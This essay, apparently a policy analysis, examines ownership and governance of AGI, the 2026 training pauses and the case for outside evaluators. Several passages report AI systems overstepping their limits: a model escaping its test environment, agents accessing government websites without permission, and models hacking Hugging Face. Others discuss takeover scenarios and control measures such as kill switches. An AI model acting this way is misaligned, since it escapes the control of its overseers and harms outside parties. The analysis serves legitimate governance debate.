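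In one version, a company issues three classes of shares that earn the same profit but carry different voting power. A class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while classes B and C might be limited to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. The company could allot class C shares to founders and other key parties. Each country's holdings might be capped at, say, 20%, so Chinese investors could own up to a fifth of an American AGI company.

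Shares with extra votes can let people who own very little of a company control it. If a company had a million shares, of which 1,000 were class C shares with 1,000 votes each and the rest were class A shares with one vote each, the class C shareholders would own 0.1% of the company but outvote everyone else by a million votes to 999,000. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, and he wants both votes and profits to be widely spread. But founders have little reason to give up control, and Anthropic's founders have kept a narrow majority of the votes on general matters.

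The main practical argument for the model is that it already roughly exists. In 2025 Bostrom pointed out that anyone could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, and that large foreign investors could probably buy into the private developers. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, which brings practice closer to the model. Governments would not need to negotiate a treaty or find hundreds of billions of dollars, and established property law would protect investors in several countries at once. Foreigners who owned part of an American company would also have less reason to sabotage it.

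The model's closeness to present practice is also its main weakness, because it leaves the most important decisions to a few executives. A Malawian could have bought an Anthropic share for $83, more than a month's average income there, and would have had no real influence over the company. Bostrom replies that the same person would have even less influence over an American national project. He is right, and this is a reason to prefer shares to nationalisation, but it does not make shares a fair way of giving people a say. The promise not to tax punitively could also rule out a measure such as Senator Sanders's 50% tax on AI companies' stock.

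Other governments might also prefer a treaty organisation like Intelsat because it could pay its members without American tax. Under open investment, the United States would take a share of the gains before foreign owners received theirs, since the country where a company is based collects most of the tax on its profits.

The designs differ as follows:

| Design | Owner | Votes | Access to the model | Security | Returns |
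|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government, perhaps with contractors | That government | Its own choice | State protection against theft | National treasury |
| Allied partnership | Allies and companies | Led by the United States | Partners first | A few guarded sites | Wide sharing is an aim |
| CERN-type laboratory | Member states | One per state, if it copies CERN | Members | Hard, with staff from many countries | Mainly knowledge |
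| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states | Member states | Controlled by the consortium | High, with no lawful rivals | Shared among members |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries and investors | Countries, by shares owned | Members, plus limited paid access for others | Model divided among founders | In proportion to shares |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | By class of share | Customers, within government rules | Company, with government help | Shareholders, after tax |

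### The first AGI project as a world government

The choice of owner would matter much more if the first AGI gave its owner lasting power over everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that this could happen in four steps:

1. If developers can make AGI reliably obedient, the project's governing board will decide whom and what it obeys.
2. AGI might then improve AI so quickly that the project soon has superintelligence.
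3. A project with the only superintelligence could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival.
4. Its board would then decide what happened to everyone, as a world government would.

The second and third steps are the most doubtful. They depend on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a project that needs three months to turn AGI into overwhelming power might succeed, but one that needs three years probably will not. Nobody knows which is more likely, so the possibility that a project could gain such power deserves some weight in choosing its owner.

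Forethought concludes that elected governments have a better claim to this power than companies. Company boards exist to run businesses and are untested as rulers. An AGI that obeyed a chief executive could make that person a dictator, and even a board that kept control would represent only a small group of shareholders. Democracies have at least some experience of limiting and replacing rulers. A government would also probably seize a private project once the project's power became obvious, so planning public control in advance would be better than improvising it in a crisis.

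The same reasoning favours several governments over one, because each could resist if another became authoritarian. Forethought would fix each country's share of the votes in advance, so that no country could seize control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It would also limit formal control to democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. Even 31% is not very reassuring, because the project might be permanent.

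Forethought also argues that most of the benefit comes from avoiding one-person rule. Moving from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending representation to everyone on earth multiplies it again by less than 100. This is a sensible way to estimate how many different moral views a government will consider, but it is a poor measure of fairness, because people who bear the risk still have a claim to a say even if hundreds of millions of others already have one.

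These conclusions are tentative and cover only what would become more desirable if a world government were a serious possibility. Forethought does not argue that a public project is best overall.

### The case for keeping companies and governments apart

Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government to become a world government, because the company's host state has police and soldiers and can take it over. This is a reason to leave AGI in private hands, because if the state runs the project itself, nobody inside the country has enough force to stop it. Bostrom describes the separation of company and government as a kind of "dual veto", since each can refuse the other.

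Anthropic and the government each used a veto in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, and the government later forced the company to withdraw two models. If the government had owned Anthropic, officials could have ordered the surveillance without a separate company to refuse, and no outside regulator could have withdrawn an unsafe model that the government wanted to keep using.

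AGI could also remove an older check on rulers, their need for many people to carry out their orders. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can leak a secret plan. A government whose AI systems analysed intelligence, policed the streets and operated weapons would need far fewer willing people. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally might then need the cooperation of only the few officials who controlled those systems.

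Defenders of a public project can answer that the separation between company and government may not last. A company with superintelligence could overpower its regulator, or the president could secretly take control of the company. This is a serious objection to relying on today's arrangement forever, but it does not justify giving up both vetoes now, while each side can still restrain the other. The case for a public project is stronger if other governments have real power inside it, because they could then replace the company as a check on the government running it.

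### Whether safeguards would bind the government

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US control. Staff would have protected ways to report dangers, and clear rules would govern pauses. A board authorized by Congress could approve or forbid major steps, while auditors and a separate risk team would check the project's work. The other three are a unit to follow foreign projects and prepare for crises, research on verifying treaties, and limits on how far AI systems may automate the project's research.

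The pause rules are unusually strong. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can halt the production line, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. To resume training, the team would have to give the board evidence that it was safe. The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints, such as before anyone used a new model for research, and work would continue only if a supermajority agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that pauses would probably be necessary, because researchers may be unable to prove in time that very advanced models are safe.

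Reports would also have to reach the top of government quickly. The US government built a system for urgent intelligence in 1959, and within a year it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would help a president who did not know that a model was dangerous, but it would not restrain one who knew and wanted to continue.

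The board is the main safeguard against such a president, and its authority would depend on whether the president could dismiss its members. In June 2025 Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose procedures Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model. The Supreme Court also let him remove members of several other independent agencies that year while their lawsuits continued. Congress could require the president to show good cause for dismissing a member, but the courts might not enforce that rule, and a replacement board could approve the training run within days.

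Secrecy would weaken Congress too. Only a few of its leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only when he became president. Whistleblowers could inform Congress, but the law protects contractors' employees who warn of a danger to public health or safety only if the danger is "substantial and specific". An engineer who thinks a model has a 5% chance of escaping control may be unable to prove that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. That would be useful as long as the people who hear the warning can act on it.

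Foreign partners could control some safeguards that a president cannot remove. Forethought's proposal would put half the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. It would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founding countries, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed.

If any one of the nine founders could shut everything down, a single mistake would stop the project. Bostrom describes a better switch, in which data centres run only while they keep receiving coded messages from enough countries. If six of the nine had to withhold their messages to stop the machines, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be below one in 10,000. But six of the other eight founders would then have to withhold their messages to stop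 an American seizure.

Physical control is a harder problem. Soldiers could surround a data centre in Virginia while engineers removed the switch. Dividing the encrypted model protects it in storage, but the computers have to decrypt it to run it, and whoever controls them might then be able to copy it. Tamper-resistant chips could make this slower and more difficult. A delay of several weeks would help if the partners could use it to cut off chips or shut their own data centres, but it might help little if the United States already had a superintelligence.

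Two earlier partnerships suggest that a government keeps such promises while it still needs its partners. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use an atomic bomb against any other country without each other's consent. Three years later Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent. By then the United States had its bomb and no longer needed British scientists. With Intelsat, the United States still needed other countries to use the satellites and allow ground stations, and it accepted the 40% limit on its votes.

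America's partners in an AGI project would have the most bargaining power before the project built AGI, while it still needed Dutch machines and Japanese materials to make its chips. They should therefore demand their vetoes, and data centres on their own territory, before supplying the equipment for the largest training runs. If they waited until after that, when the project had AGI, they might no longer have anything the United States needed.

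## What developers owe before governments have decided

Every design for public control of AGI depends on laws or treaties that do not exist yet, and companies are training more capable models in the meantime. Suppose a developer accepts that the people it endangers should have a say, but Congress is divided, no treaty is close, and officials might abuse any power they gained over AI. The developer could stop, continue under conditions that outsiders can check, or press for rules that would bind both it and its rivals. The leading developers have continued, and a common defence is that if they stopped, someone worse would take the lead.

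### The argument from worse competitors

The argument has four premises:

1. If a careful company stops, other companies will build AGI anyway.
2. Those companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
3. The careful company makes a catastrophe less likely by staying in the race.
4. A company may endanger people without their consent if stopping would leave them in greater danger.

In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic with rough numbers. He argued that if AGI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% when anyone else does, then Anthropic would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 40% by stopping on its own.

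That comparison assumes that Anthropic would certainly finish first. Among three equally fast companies it would have one chance in three, so the risk would be (1/3 × 20%) + (2/3 × 40%), or about 33%. Its presence might also change how its rivals behave:

| What the careful company does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stops, and a rival builds AGI | 40% |
| Continues and is certain to be first | 20% |
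| Continues with one chance in three of being first | 33% |
| The same, but competition makes rivals hastier and raises their risk to 50% | 40% |
| The same, but its example makes rivals more careful and lowers their risk to 30% | 27% |

These figures are only illustrations, but they show how much depends on the third premise. If the careful company makes its rivals hastier, it can cancel all the good its caution does.

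The first premise is the easiest to defend. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped, another American company, also ahead of China, would probably take its place within months. Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state will build AGI first is therefore a good reason for American companies not to stop together without a deal, but a much weaker reason for any one of them not to stop alone.

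Founders of AI companies have often believed the second premise about their rivals. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead. Some of its senior staff later left to found Anthropic, which they hoped would take safety more seriously. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023. At most one of these companies can be the safest, and each new one added another project that could go wrong.

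Amodei supports the third premise with what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to the others. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. There is also some public evidence for this. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied safeguards to its models' abilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies.

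But Amodei concedes that a company sets the strongest example when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He also considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. Since Amodei agrees that a company can still set an example from second place, the argument is a reason for Anthropic to stay near the front, but a much weaker reason to be first.

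The fourth premise is moral. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought that George could reasonably refuse anyway, because people are responsible for what they do themselves in a way that they are not for what others do. Possible victims of the weapons might still prefer that George accept, but only because he would work slowly, and he could not use that as an excuse if he worked harder than anyone else in the laboratory.

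The premise is more plausible as a plea of necessity. In an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people would forgive him but expect him to burn no more than he needs, admit what he did and pay for the damage. A developer that pleads necessity should likewise go no faster than it must to keep a worse rival from leading, let outsiders check its claims, and help end the emergency it uses as its excuse.

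### When a company should stop

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that slowing down is not enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver has to stop the car. He first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 after reading the details.

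The comparison captures the uncertainty well but leaves out the other developers. One company cannot save humanity by stopping while the others continue. Still, a company should stop, even alone, if it cannot control the models it is training, just as an airline that finds cracks in its planes' wings must ground them even if its competitors keep flying. The company cannot justify continuing by arguing that its competitors are worse, because a company that has lost control of its models can hardly claim to be safer.

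Stopping might also persuade others to stop. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Only if the talks failed would developers resume, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. One company's pause would be a weaker signal than a national one, but governments would find it harder to dismiss than an essay because it would cost the company money.

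Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. That promise means little unless outsiders know what evidence would lead the company to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its firmer commitments to pause unilaterally. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company", partly because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

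Anthropic's position is not simply hypocritical. A country can sincerely want a disarmament treaty while keeping its weapons until the others sign. But the statement is right about the February decision, because a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when its rivals do not pause.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also disclosed early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety policy.

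OpenAI paused training again from September 20 to October 1, after disclosing that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On September 28 OpenAI also postponed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". These decisions show that a leading developer can stop training without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI set the bar itself, and it alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

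On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft; the delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

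Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how much these measures would postpone various milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the effect of waiting periods on the arrival of superintelligence:

| Measure | AI Futures Project's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
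| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | Superintelligence 126 days later |

The six-week delay gains only days because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period gains more time, but researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimated effect of the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

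In September Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait would gain about a tenth of a year. Amodei also feared that a badly aligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, so by his own reckoning Anthropic had very little time. Better security is a benefit in addition to the postponement. Six weeks of it could matter more than the two or three days suggest, because all of Anthropic's other precautions would lose much of their value if a thief copied the new model.

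Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, but outsiders should not have to depend on employees to expose one.

The delay does not seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have thought the delay too short to matter. But the rise counts against the fear that investors will punish any company that slows down.

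### Conditions that outsiders can check

Amodei's September essay set out a three-step plan whose steps need not happen in order. Each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and had begun working with some by the end of November.

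Evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. That matters because developers can miss serious problems in their own training. *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face. A company may also ignore what its own staff find. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders.

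Karpf, who rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, also notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in the company. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, who approved Enron's misleading accounts before it collapsed in 2001. He also quotes a critic who argues that METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei offers as an example, has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

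METR soon gave some evidence of its independence. Its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on confidential examples, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

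A captured evaluator would hardly have published that, so Karpf's prediction has not come true yet. But the review supports his complaint that evaluators lack authority, since METR could only publish its opinion. The review also weakens Anthropic's claim to be the safer competitor. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that safety will disappear as they improve. A company in that position should agree beforehand not to train a more capable model until an outside evaluator is satisfied with the company's methods.

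The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, would make outside checks standard across the industry. The text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
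2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. If they followed the accord in full, some would have much better oversight than before. But the auditor would report to the company's own board, which could read about a serious danger and continue anyway. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, so a regulator cannot punish a company merely for ignoring it. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act if a company misled its customers about following the accord. Karpf cites the agency's former chair, Lina Khan, who thinks it could already be much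 more aggressive towards AI companies.

### Pressing for rules that bind the company

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 had signed by September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

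These people know the technology well and would probably lose money if it slowed down, so their letter is better evidence of danger than a warning from a competitor. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

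A developer can ask for regulation sincerely or as a way to put off acting itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives, but its detailed proposals dealt with cybersecurity. OpenAI promised proposals on the pace of development "soon". Karpf suspects Amodei of wanting only rules that help Anthropic, such as a law requiring its rivals to adopt tests it already runs.

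Amodei's later proposals, which would let the government block Anthropic's own models, partly answer this. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even when they comply with AI regulations. Once Congress drafts a bill that would delay Anthropic's products, the company's lobbying will be better evidence than either essay.

Pressing for rules is the most useful of the three duties if it succeeds, because a law would also bind worse competitors. But a developer could press for years without success while endangering people, so pressing for rules cannot replace outside checks or stopping when control fails.

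A developer that distrusts the government can still make a legally binding commitment. It could sign a contract with an independent trust, promising not to begin a training run until named evaluators had approved its safeguards. The contract would let the trust sue if the developer broke that promise. OpenAI has already accepted legal conditions from two state attorneys general. A court might be reluctant to order a company to halt its research, and the company would choose the trust's first members. But the company could no longer drop the commitment just by revising its published policy.

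### Antitrust law and agreements among rivals

American antitrust law lets each company slow down on its own, but if an agreement among rivals to delay new models were illegal, anyone it harmed could sue for three times their losses.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11, 2026, that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Amodei's essay appeared the next day. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported it, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already disagreed (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

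Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest one. Several executives praising the same essay looks more like a shared opinion than an agreement, but a private meeting to set dates for training runs would put the companies at much greater legal risk.

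Good intentions might not make an agreement between AI companies to slow down legal. A society of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that competitors who think competition is too dangerous in their industry must take the argument to Congress. The rule is inconvenient for AI companies that want to slow down, but it fits the view that AGI is a collective matter, because it stops a few executives from privately deciding the pace for everyone.

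Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman has argued that safety work need not wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption would be risky, because companies allowed to agree to delay products could also use their meetings to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

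A company can already get such guidance by describing a planned arrangement to the Justice Department, which will say whether it intends to challenge the plan. In 2020 the department used this procedure to let medical suppliers cooperate during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its answer would not prevent customers from suing, so an agreement on the pace of training might still need a law. But competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for that law, and none needs an exemption to admit evaluators or delay its own model.

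### Asking the public directly

A company that wants public permission could ask for it, and in 2023 two leading developers experimented with public consultation. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants to teams that would test ways for the public to help set rules for AI systems. One sample question was when a chatbot should criticise public figures. OpenAI said the results would not bind it, at least for now.

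Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) went further by training an experimental model on principles the company had collected from about 1,000 Americans. The public's principles overlapped with the company's own by about half, and the new model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's list. Because of this work, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights the next year to the rules for Claude, its commercial model.

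So consultation did change how a product behaved, but not whether or when either company built its next model, which both treated as settled.

A developer could ask the harder question without waiting for a government. It could pay an independent organisation to choose a citizens' assembly by lottery from many countries, give the members its confidential test results, and promise in an enforceable contract not to begin a training run if they refused. Only the developer would have given the members this authority, and their refusal would not stop its rivals. But they could at least judge whether the people in danger should accept the argument that worse competitors would otherwise go ahead. Ireland's citizens' assembly spent five weekends on abortion, so one of similar length would have fitted into Anthropic's six-week delay.
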